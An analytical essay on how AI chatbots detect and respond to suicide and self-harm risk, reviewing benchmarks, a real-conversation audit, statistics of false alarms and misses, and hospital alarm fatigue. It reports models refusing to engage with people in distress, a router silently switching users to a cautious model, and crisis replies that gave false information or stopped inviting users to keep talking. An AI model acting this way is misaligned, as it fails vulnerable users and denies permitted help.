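In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested how well it judged medical urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) also reports whether a crisis banner appeared in seven scenarios that involved suicidal thoughts. The researchers wrote each scenario with and without laboratory results and vital signs, then made 16 variants of each version by changing details such as the patient's race and gender. The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 responses.

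| Scenario type, as the study classifies it | Scenarios | Responses with a banner |
|---|---|---|
| Active suicidal thoughts, method identified | 3 | 16 of 96 (17%) |
| Active suicidal thoughts, no method identified | 3 | 23 of 96 (24%) |
| Passive suicidal thoughts | 1 | 2 of 32 (6%) |

Four of the seven scenarios never produced a banner. In another, a patient with a method in mind got the banner in all 16 variants without medical data and in none with the data. The pattern was reversed in a different scenario, where the banner appeared in all 16 variants with the data and in 7 of 16 without.

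In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts only weakly support that. The first two rates in the table each come from a single scenario, and the lowest rate is for the passive scenario. All 23 banners in the middle row come from a scenario that also has "passive suicidal ideation" in its title. Moving that scenario to the bottom row would raise the passive rate to 39% and reduce the middle rate to zero.

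Before peer review, the finding rested on one scenario, in which medical data seemed to suppress the banner. After a reviewer asked for more, Ramaswamy and colleagues added five scenarios and concluded that the banner was "unpredictably inconsistent", which fits the counts better. The 224 results are still less evidence than their number suggests. In 12 of the 14 scenario versions, the banner appeared either every time or never, so the 16 variants of each version were mostly repeats of one test.

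Reviewers also doubted that real users write like the test prompts, which set out symptoms and history under headings and demanded a one-letter answer. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) makes a similar objection to the study's results on medical urgency. An unusual layout might also make a banner's trigger less reliable. The model may recognize the danger even when no banner appears. In the psychiatric cases with one agreed level of urgency, ChatGPT Health's own advice understated the urgency in only one of 64 responses. Every scenario in the banner test involved suicidal thoughts, so the test can't measure the false alarm rate.

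### Grading the reply instead of the alarm

A model without a separate detector can still recognise a crisis and show in its reply that it has done so, so developers often grade replies. These grades combine how well the model notices the risk with how well it responds.

Anthropic published three such tests with its late-2025 models. The first uses single synthetic messages, and the second uses longer conversations that graders check for behaviors such as clarifying questions and overbearing offers of help. In the third, a newer model continues real conversations from the middle. Users had shared these conversations as feedback, and older Claude models had sometimes responded badly in them. The newer model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so this "prefilled" test measures whether it can recover from a bad start.

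| Appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Prefilled real conversations | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The three models scored almost the same on the single-message test, but Opus 4.1 did far worse than the others in conversation. *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026) also found that models are much worse at detecting crises in dialogues than in static texts. The study used 600 dialogues that clinicians had labelled turn by turn.

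Anthropic also measured refusals of harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research. None of the models refused more than 0.075% of them. This measure would miss some false alarms, such as a reply that answered the question but added an unnecessary helpline number. Anthropic ran the tests without its system prompt, so the results reflect what the model learned in training, not the behavior of the full product.

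OpenAI reported that its October 2025 models were over 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen because they were likely to go wrong. That figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 86%, because each company wrote its own scenarios and definition of a good reply.

Spring Health, a mental health company, developed VERA-MH, an open test that other developers can run. Language models play users with different levels of suicide risk and different willingness to talk about it, and another model, the judge, grades the chatbot's replies. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked the grading on 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians rated each conversation with the same scoring guide as the judge. The judge's ratings matched the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians' matched one another.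 But the judge caught only 77–85% of the consensus ratings of high potential for harm, depending on which model was used as the judge.

The scoring guide also builds in answers to questions on which experts and developers disagree. It counts a false alarm as a minor fault and a missed risk as a serious one. It rates a chatbot as potentially harmful if it doesn't ask about suicidal thoughts when a user may be at risk. GPT-4o, acting as judge, failed half of the conversations on that point. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 tells Claude to avoid safety assessment questions, so Claude could lose marks on VERA-MH for following its instructions.

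Simulated users are another weak point. Clinicians rated their communication as only somewhat realistic, and found that the amount they disclosed matched what the designers intended in 36.5% of ratings. Detectors have the most trouble with people who hint at danger, so a test needs simulated users who hold back information when they are designed to.

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) used text by real users instead. It sorted 2,046 test messages from 12 public datasets into six kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm, panic and violent thoughts, plus a category for no crisis. Five models answered every message three times. GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek v3.2 gave very few harmful replies, while GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave markedly more, and all five handled indirect signs of risk poorly. GPT-4o-mini, one of the five models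 tested, had also assigned the crisis labels, after agreeing best with human experts on a smaller set. Any labeling errors it made would carry into the results.

Automated judges can be consistently wrong. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, the Llama judge gave the same verdicts in three repeated runs, but it marked 55 of 65 replies as needing a crisis resource when all 65 already contained one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a resource was present, it found one in 54 of those 55.

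### The audit of 20,000 real conversations

The chatbot Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. It can offer crisis resources, such as the American 988 lifeline, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and can show a banner. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined how often both failed. It used 10,000 randomly chosen conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model acting as judge read each conversation four times. Two psychologists reviewed any conversation that the judge flagged and the classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements.

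| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians found no suicide or self-harm risk | 231 | 33 | 264 |
| Clinicians confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed risk, but no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

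In December, the auditors raised the threshold for flagging a conversation because the September rule had produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing. In September, 84% of the conversations that reached a clinician were not cases.

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user mentioned "SH" ambiguously at the end of the session. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no hotline. In the third, Ash calmed an urge to self-harm without offering resources, and the user later left grateful feedback. Stamatis and colleagues counted all three as misses, though a clinician might consider the third a success.

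The paper's headline failure rate, 0.38%, is 3 divided by the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. But 264 of the 800 were not cases, so Ash could not have missed them. Another 456 did not go to the clinicians because the classifier had already caught them. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, the failure rate was 3.8%. If all 456 classifier detections were real cases, the rate among all known cases would be 3 in 536, or 0.56%. The paper defines its main measure as a share of clinician-confirmed cases, which suggests the denominator should be 80.

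Three failures is a minimum, whatever the denominator. The judge did not flag the other 19,200 conversations, and clinicians did not review them in this part of the audit. If the judge, the classifier and Ash all missed the same person, the auditors would not have known.

To look for such cases, Stamatis and colleagues drew 600 conversations at random from the full 20,000 and had clinicians review them without seeing any automated labels. The clinicians found six cases. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six, and the judge had flagged all six along with five conversations that were not cases. The judge's specificity was 99.2% and its PPV 55%. Its measured sensitivity was 100%, but with only six cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%.

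Stamatis and colleagues found no failures in this sample, from which they derive an upper limit of 0.50% on the failure rate. The limit is a share of all conversations, most of which involve no risk. Since 1% of the sampled conversations were cases, a chatbot that never offered crisis resources would have a failure rate of only about 1%. A limit of 0.50% is therefore compatible with missing about half of the people at risk. Across 20,000 conversations, it allows about a hundred failures, compared with the three that the audit found. Stamatis and colleagues put the likely total at between 3 and 5.5, but this assumes that Ash did as well in cases the judge missed as in cases the judge caught. That may be wrong, because cases that are hard for the judge may also be hard for Ash.

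The audit still gives better evidence than any of the simulated tests, because it shows how rare the cases are and includes a check on unflagged conversations. But it covers people who chose a mental health app and agreed to share their data, so its results may not apply to general-purpose assistants.

### Why misses are hard to find

Most companies can easily count false alarms by reading what the detector flagged. Missed cases are in the unflagged traffic, which hardly anyone reads. If reviewers calculate sensitivity only from known cases, they overstate it. Statisticians call this verification bias, because whether someone verifies a case depends on whether the detector flagged it.

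Suppose 100,000 conversations include 200 true cases. A detector flags 1,000 conversations, and reviewers read them all and find 120 true cases. User complaints reveal another 10. The company now knows of 130 cases, 120 of which its detector caught, so the detector's sensitivity appears to be 92%. Its actual sensitivity is 120 out of 200, or 60%, but the company can't calculate this because it doesn't know about 70 of the 80 cases the detector missed.

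Reviewers who read a random sample of 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged conversations might easily find no cases, because such a sample would contain 0.8 on average.

Finding no misses is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose a detector misses a share *m* of all cases. The chance that it catches every one of *n* independent cases is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

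(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Copewell's testers reported that their system detected crises in 30 of 30 scenarios. By this rule, the real miss rate could be as high as 10%. It could be higher still, because some of the 30 scenarios were exaggerated remarks meant to test for false alarms, not true cases. The rule also assumes that the test cases resemble the ones the system will meet.

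To show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of cases, reviewers would need to test it on about 300 true cases and find no misses. At OpenAI's estimated base rates, a random sample containing that many cases would have to cover about 200,000 weekly users, or 600,000 messages if the detector judges messages separately.

Stratified sampling reduces the work. Reviewers divide the traffic into groups, or strata, by how likely each is to contain cases, and read a larger share of the likelier groups. They then weight each case they find by the number of conversations it represents. In the invented example, a second detector might pick out 2,000 suspicious conversations from the 99,000 unflagged ones, including 60 of the 80 missed cases. If reviewers read 500 of the 2,000, they should find about 15 cases. Each represents four conversations, so their estimate for this group is 60 cases.

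The remaining 97,000 conversations still make the estimate of the detector's sensitivity uncertain. If reviewers read 1,000 of them and find no cases, they would estimate sensitivity at 120 out of 180, or 67%. If they had found a single case, it would have counted as 97, and the estimate would have fallen to 43%. Even with none found, the group could contain up to 291 cases by the 3/*n* rule, which would put sensitivity as low as 25%. Better strata help, but reviewers still have to read many ordinary conversations to rule out misses among them.

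The Ash audit has the main parts of this design. The judge flags a suspicious group, clinicians review the cases in it that the classifier did not catch, and a random sample covers the cases outside it. A larger random sample would narrow the range of three to a hundred failures.

### Correcting a flag rate

An uncorrected count of flags includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If the base rate is *p*, the detector's flag rate should be:

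flag rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives a correction that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*p* = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In December, the judge in the Ash audit flagged 224 of 10,000 conversations, or 2.24%. Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, as measured on the random sample, gives a base rate of about 1.4%. More than a third of the flags would then be false alarms. This estimate depends heavily on the judge's specificity, which has a confidence interval of 98.1% to 99.7%. Across that interval, the estimated base rate rises more than fivefold, from about 0.35% to 1.9%.

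The correction can also show that something is wrong with the inputs. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* applied a classifier to 620,699 conversations to find those about mental health, a much wider category than crises. Compared with human ratings, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. It flagged 4.90% of the conversations under a broad definition and 0.21% under a narrow one. At that specificity, false alarms alone should make up about 5% of the collection, so the correction gives a base rate slightly below zero for the broad definition.

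The collection does contain such conversations, so the classifier probably made fewer false alarms there than on the items with human ratings. The reported PPV of 67% implies that about 10% of those rated items were true cases, so they were probably not a random sample. The correction only works if reviewers measure sensitivity and specificity on the same kind of traffic that produced the flag rate. OpenAI has not published either figure, so no one else can correct its 0.15% figure for users.

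### When clinicians disagree

All these calculations treat the clinicians' labels as the truth. How far that is justified depends on what the clinicians have to decide. In the Ash audit, they only had to decide whether suicide or self-harm risk was present and whether Ash had given resources, and two reviewers agreed on 97% of conversations. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 50 clinicians rated the urgency of psychiatric case summaries on a four-level scale, and pairs of them agreed 63.1% of the time. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time. Clinicians in the VERA-MH study disagreed on about a quarter of their ratings, most often over whether a response was "best practice" or had "high potential for harm".

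Disagreement limits the accuracy that a detector can show. Suppose each message has a correct yes-or-no label, and each clinician finds it with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

An agreement of 75% means that *a* is about 85%. A perfect detector would then match a single clinician's labels only 85% of the time, and the other 15% would be counted as its errors. A detector that scored 95% against one such clinician would have learned that clinician's habits, including the mistakes.

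Panels of clinicians help if their errors are independent. At 85% accuracy each, a majority of three clinicians would be right about 94% of the time, and a majority of five about 97%. But some messages are ambiguous to everyone, and adding clinicians can't reveal what the user meant. The psychiatric triage study allowed for this by accepting either of two neighbouring levels of urgency in borderline cases.

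Small labeling error rates also matter more when cases are rare. If reviewers wrongly mark just 0.1% of safe conversations as cases, and real cases make up 0.15% of all conversations, about 40% of the labeled cases will be mistakes. A detector that caught every real case and correctly ignored the mistakes would appear to have a sensitivity of about 60%.

### Checking the scores themselves

Sensitivity and specificity describe a detector at one threshold. If the detector gives each conversation a probability of risk, a reliability diagram shows whether those probabilities match how often risk is actually present. Reviewers sort conversations into bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). For each bin, they plot the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of true cases on the vertical axis. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. Scores are too high where the points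 fall below it and too low where they fall above it.

When events are rare, nearly all conversations fall into the first bin of a reliability diagram. A detector could score one group at 0.001 and another at 0.05, a fiftyfold difference in risk, and the diagram would combine them into a single point. Narrower bins or a logarithmic scale separate the two groups but leave few true cases in each. Ten cases in 10,000 conversations are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. To measure the rate to within 20%, reviewers would need about 100 cases, which means labelling about 100,000 conversations for that one point.

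In the high-scoring bins, by contrast, cases are common but conversations are few, so each point may rest on a few dozen labels. Developers can fill these bins by adding cases to the test set, as long as they weight the results back to the real base rate. A detector that outputs only yes or no, like the judge in a single reading of an Ash conversation, gives no probabilities to plot.

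## What false alarms cost: alarm fatigue in hospitals and in conversation

When only 12% of alarms are true, about seven people get an unneeded response for every one who needs it. How much that matters depends on how the unneeded responses affect the people who receive them. In hospitals, bedside monitors sound an alarm whenever a heart rate, blood pressure or other reading leaves its set range, and most of those alarms call for no action. Nurses who hear many of them may respond more slowly or stop responding, which clinicians call alarm fatigue.

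### Alarms in intensive care

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six types of arrhythmia against the stored traces and found that 88.8% were false.

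One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the monitor's channels, set off 45% of the alarms that were checked. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still have been false.

True alarms often didn't call for treatment either. The monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding those of one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of the 168 lasted at least 30 seconds, and according to guidelines, shorter episodes don't need drug treatment. Those 12 came from six patients, five of whom died.

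Drew and colleagues also describe a death that the press reported in 2010. The patient's monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

### Do nurses slow down?

A single death can't show how common the effect is. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, looked for the effect by filming 36 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia for 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. By that standard, 12.9% of the alarms in intensive care and 1.0% of those on an ordinary ward were actionable. Many of the rest were accurate readings that required no action.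 A chatbot's alarm can also be accurate but require no action, for instance when a user mentions suicidal thoughts that a therapist already knows about.

The researchers then timed how long nurses took to reach or look into the room after a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was with the child. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms for the same child in the previous two hours.

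| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, half answered within | Intensive care, 90% answered within | Ward, half answered within | Ward, 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

A statistical model fitted to these times estimates that the response time rises from 2.8 to 5.3 to 8.5 minutes in intensive care, and from 7.7 to 11.5 to 15.6 minutes on the ward. In the raw ward data, though, the median response time was slightly shorter for the noisiest children than for the quietest, although nurses left some of the noisiest children's alarms for an hour. The noisiest group contributed only 58 alarms on the ward and 27 in intensive care, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain.

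Fatigue is one explanation, but the sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. A nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours may be busier. The nurse may also have checked on the patient several times already and have good reason to think the next alarm can wait. An observer outside the room could not tell that reasonable judgment from fatigue.

AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) summarises a later, larger ward study by Bonafide's group. Becker's Hospital Review reports an adjusted median response time of 10.4 minutes and 50 actionable alarms out of 11,745, so a nurse who ignored every alarm would have been right more than 99% of the time.

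A Swedish study, *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), found much less slowing across 396,011 alarms from three emergency departments. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds, and that time grew by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour. The two busier departments averaged about 120 alarms an hour, so doubling the number of alarms there would add roughly a second. Staff took a median of 132 seconds to confirm less severe alarms, and that time grew by one second for about every five extra alarms an hour.

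Staff can confirm an alarm at the monitor without assessing the patient, and Johansson and colleagues couldn't tell which alarms were true. Their interviews were also less reassuring than the response times they measured. One nurse compared the monitors to the boy who cried wolf, and some staff thought colleagues were slow to answer clinical alarms. Others believed everyone still hurried to the severe ones, as the response times suggest. People may be able to ignore minor alarms and still respond to major ones, provided the two sound different.

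*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not settled how strongly alarm load is linked to fatigue, or how to measure fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German hospital and found that those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. With so few nurses, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

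### Compliance and reliance

Researchers who study automatic warnings distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing when it is silent on the assumption that it would sound if something were wrong.

False alarms mainly damage compliance. Bonafide and colleagues cite laboratory experiments from the 1990s in which people exposed to many false alarms quickly learned to ignore alarms or answer them slowly. One experiment, by Bliss and colleagues, concerned "probability matching", the tendency to answer alarms about as often as they prove true. If nurses on the Philadelphia ward had matched probabilities exactly, they would have answered one alarm in a hundred. Doctors who click past drug-interaction warnings in prescribing software have become less compliant in the same way.

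Misses mainly damage reliance. A nurse whose monitor stayed silent while a patient collapsed will go back to checking patients in person, which takes time but may catch the next emergency the monitor misses. The effects of misses and false alarms probably overlap, since people who no longer believe an alarm have little reason to trust its silence.

The total effect of an alarm depends on compliance as well as on the detector. If staff ignore true alarms as often as false ones, then:

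share of cases that get a response = sensitivity × share of alarms acted on

A less sensitive detector can help more people if staff act on more of its alarms. In a hypothetical example, one detector catches 90% of cases, but its false alarms have worn staff down until they act on only 60% of its alarms, so 54% of cases get a response. Another is stricter and catches only 76%, but staff act on 90% of its alarms, so 68% of cases get a response. How far this applies to a chatbot depends on whether the response needs anyone's cooperation. A helpline number helps only if the user reads it and decides to call, while a rule that withholds information works even if the user isn't paying attention.

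Reliance matters most for people outside the conversation. A parent who has switched on alerts for a teenager's account may take the absence of alerts as good news. Hospital staff usually discover a collapse that an alarm missed, but a parent may never learn of a conversation that should have triggered an alert, and then nothing corrects the parent's confidence. This is a conjecture about parents, but it follows from what reliance is.

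### A sepsis alarm with both faults

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how an alarm can undermine both kinds of trust at once. Epic, an American maker of hospital records software, built it to warn staff when a patient may develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who would not, the model ranked the first as higher risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on inpatients in which the model, at its standard threshold, had a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. With sepsis in 7% of stays, a model with those figures would alert staff about roughly a fifth of all patients and miss two-thirds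 of those who developed sepsis.

Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when it began. The researchers thought that definition was too imprecise to be useful to a hospital.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and found it better than the first at every site. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, its PPV was 13–26%, compared with 7–14% for the first version. But a nurse who gets an alert wants to know whether the patient is about to become septic, and the PPV for sepsis within four hours of a given score was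 only 2–4%. The short window accounts for most of the drop. When Wong and colleagues counted sepsis at any time in the stay, the PPV of the same scores returned to 13–26%, so many alerts were for patients who did develop sepsis, but outside the four-hour window.

The model also recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a PPV of 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for every true one, and describes that load as probably unsustainable in routine care. A chatbot detector that scores every message can likewise set off many alarms for one user. A company might truthfully report the PPV per user even though its reviewers handle alarms one by one. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts and simulated doing so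 for eight hours. Anthropic similarly pauses for two hours between crisis banners.

According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the first version of the sepsis model in April 2020, in the first weeks of Covid-19, after nurses reported too many of them. The alerts may have become less accurate as the mix of patients changed. But many patients were very ill, and even accurate alerts can disrupt care when there aren't enough staff to answer them.

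### What a quieter alarm gives up

Johansson and colleagues cite earlier hospital projects that cut heart alarms by 9% to 50% by adjusting thresholds and preparing patients' skin so that electrodes stick properly. Better electrode contact removes false alarms and should not lose any true ones, but changing a threshold may lose some.

Delaying an alarm can work well when true events last longer than false ones. In the one San Francisco unit that monitored a heart-trace change used to detect reduced blood flow to the heart, 91% of the 6,196 alarms for it ended within a minute. The change has to last at least a minute to count as a sign of reduced blood flow, so a one-minute delay would have silenced those alarms and made the rest sound a minute late.

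Staff can't always tell which alarms were useless. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a newborn unit where 94% of blood oxygen alarms were low priority, and two-thirds of those stopped without anyone silencing them. The baby may have recovered unaided, or a nurse may have heard the alarm and turned up the oxygen, but the stored data looked identical in both cases. A chatbot company would have the same problem with a user who sees a banner with a helpline number and changes the subject, because the banner may have annoyed that person or helped.

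Hospitals can also train staff instead of changing the alarms. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and to 46.9% afterwards. For more than half of the alarms, nurses still responded late, pressed the silence button or did not respond.

To judge whether any of these changes helps, someone must also count the emergencies that the quieter system misses. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* reports such a figure for an emergency department where an earlier alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it. The developers set the new alert's threshold to avoid fatigue, and it caught 76% of cases against a target of 80%. The department accepted missing about four more cases in every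 hundred to get an alert that its staff might heed. By the formula above, this trade is worthwhile if it raises the share of alarms that clinicians act on by more than about a twentieth.

### Who would tire of a chatbot's alarms?

Human reviewers are the closest match to nurses. The hypothetical detector with 99% specificity would flag about 11,300 of every million weekly ChatGPT users. About 12% of those flags would be correct, which is close to the share of actionable alarms in the Philadelphia intensive care unit. Assuming, for illustration, that each case takes three minutes to read, a week's flags would take about 570 hours, the full working time of 14 people. With 99.9% specificity, the work would take three people.

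The Ash auditors raised their threshold because their clinicians could not keep up, but they did not measure whether the clinicians grew less careful. Based on the hospital evidence, it is reasonable to guess that reviewers of chatbot conversations will tire too. They may hold up better than nurses, though, because reading flagged cases is their whole job and an alarm doesn't call them away from another patient.

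Users who have seen a helpline message many times might learn to skip it, as people skip cookie notices. They might also switch to a chatbot with fewer safeguards, or stop mentioning how they feel. Research on stigma gives some support to the last possibility, since people who have felt judged for a mental illness may later refuse to disclose it. But that research concerns reactions from other people, and it is conjecture that a banner or a change of tone has the same effect. A company could test whether users learn to skip the message by randomly varying how often it repeats and comparing how many users open it on the third showing.

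A model doesn't tire, but we can conjecture two ways that training could produce behaviour similar to alarm fatigue. Suppose a developer collects conversations that a detector flagged, most of them false alarms, and rewards a crisis reply in all of them. The model may learn to give a helpline number whenever the word "die" appears, regardless of context. If raters instead mark down needless crisis replies, and nearly all the examples are needless, the model may learn to ignore the word even when the user means it.

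A model that learns to refuse dangerous requests can apparently also start refusing people in distress who have requested nothing dangerous. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) computed patterns of activity inside language models that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, without using any examples about suicide or self-harm. In the two models that refused most often, these patterns predicted fairly well which posts about suicidal thoughts the model would refuse to engage with.

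### What ChatGPT users complained about

In September 2025, OpenAI began routing sensitive messages to a more cautious model, which led to the best-documented user reaction to a crisis mode. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* describes paying customers who objected that they could not turn the switching off and often could not tell when it happened. One complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers".

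The complaints continued when OpenAI staff invited questions on Reddit about a later model, GPT-5.1. The Decoder counted more than 1,200 comments within hours, most of them sharply critical. Users reported that the router had reacted to venting about work, emotional remarks with no suicidal intent, and fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons games. Some who objected were neurodivergent or under stress and had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts, and one accused the company of denying service to people who were safe and only wanted to vent.

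These reports show that some people resented the switch, but not how many. The Decoder notes that the forum attracts unusually engaged and technical users, while most ChatGPT users never choose a model. Many of the critics were also attached to GPT-4o, an older model they found warmer, and would have disliked a correct switch as much as a mistaken one. Outsiders can't check which switches were mistaken, because they have only the user's account of the conversation. Users who reacted by hiding their distress are also unlikely to have posted about it on Reddit.

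### A few seconds of a user's time

The strongest reason to doubt the hospital comparison is scale. According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, an intensive care nurse on duty reacts to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient, which takes up 35% of the nurse's working time. A person who sends a chatbot 20 messages a day, with a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them, would see about one unneeded banner every five days. The person can dismiss the banner with a click and doesn't have to do anything else.

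False alarms also take up little time per true alarm. For messages, the hypothetical detector raised about 22 false alarms for each true one. If reading a false banner takes three seconds, reaching one person at risk takes about a minute of other people's time in total. By that measure, Anthropic's preference for erring toward offering unneeded support seems sound, at least for a banner. Asking directly about suicide may do almost as little harm, since research in clinical settings has found that the question does not give people suicidal thoughts and may reduce them.

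But averages can mislead, as they did in San Francisco, where one patient set off almost half of the alarms the nurses checked. Suppose a million users each send 20 messages a day and 1% of those messages wrongly trigger a banner, for a total of 200,000 banners a day. If half of them go to 1% of the users, those 10,000 people see ten a day each, while everyone else sees about one every ten days.

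The 10,000 would include novelists, people with a dark sense of humour, and people with long-standing depression who often write about how bad they feel. This last group is more likely than most to need the helpline one day. If users do learn to skip the banner after seeing it repeatedly, they will be the first to do so. The complaints from people who used ChatGPT to manage stress fit this pattern, though a few comments aren't enough to confirm it.

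### When the alarm is right and the response is wrong

A poorly designed crisis mode can also harm the people it correctly identifies. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 practising and trainee therapists played fictional clients in conversations with the open model OLMo-2-32b. In each of seven turns, the client disclosed one more risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or a past attempt. The therapists worded the disclosures themselves and checked each reply for five things clinicians would expect, including a clear acknowledgement of the risk and an invitation to keep talking.

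Only 14% of the 829 replies invited the client to continue, and invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When a client disclosed past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% in the first turn and 0.8% in the seventh. Invitations declined even though the model became more likely to name the risk over the same turns. Throughout, it nearly always expressed sympathy and urged the client to seek help.

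Judd and colleagues warn that a person who has confided in a chatbot may experience this as dismissal or abandonment, and may be less willing to seek help afterwards. They did not test this on users. Therapists judged replies to invented clients, and the researchers drew on clinical practice and research on stigma to infer how real users might feel. Each turn also added exactly one risk factor, so conversation length might explain part of the decline. OLMo-2-32b is only one model, which the researchers chose for its openness rather than its popularity.

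Goel and colleagues tested eight models on more than 3,000 social media posts about suicide or self-harm. At baseline, Phi-4-mini refused to engage with 21–28% of the posts, depending on the collection they came from, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 10–19%. Most of the other models rarely refused, but replies could still be poor when a model did engage. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, the share of replies with at least one fault on a 29-item checklist ranged from 18% to 64% across models. The checklist covered inattention, stigma, false information, uncritical agreement and overconfidence.

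The researchers then gave the models labels describing the suicidal or self-harm content of each post, which is roughly what a detector's alarm does. On the Reddit posts, Llama's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with a fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. That share rose significantly for four of the eight models and fell significantly for none. On another collection, the labels made Gemma-3-27B less inattentive, but the share of its replies with false information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. The false information included unreliable or irrelevant support services and inappropriate advice to escalate.

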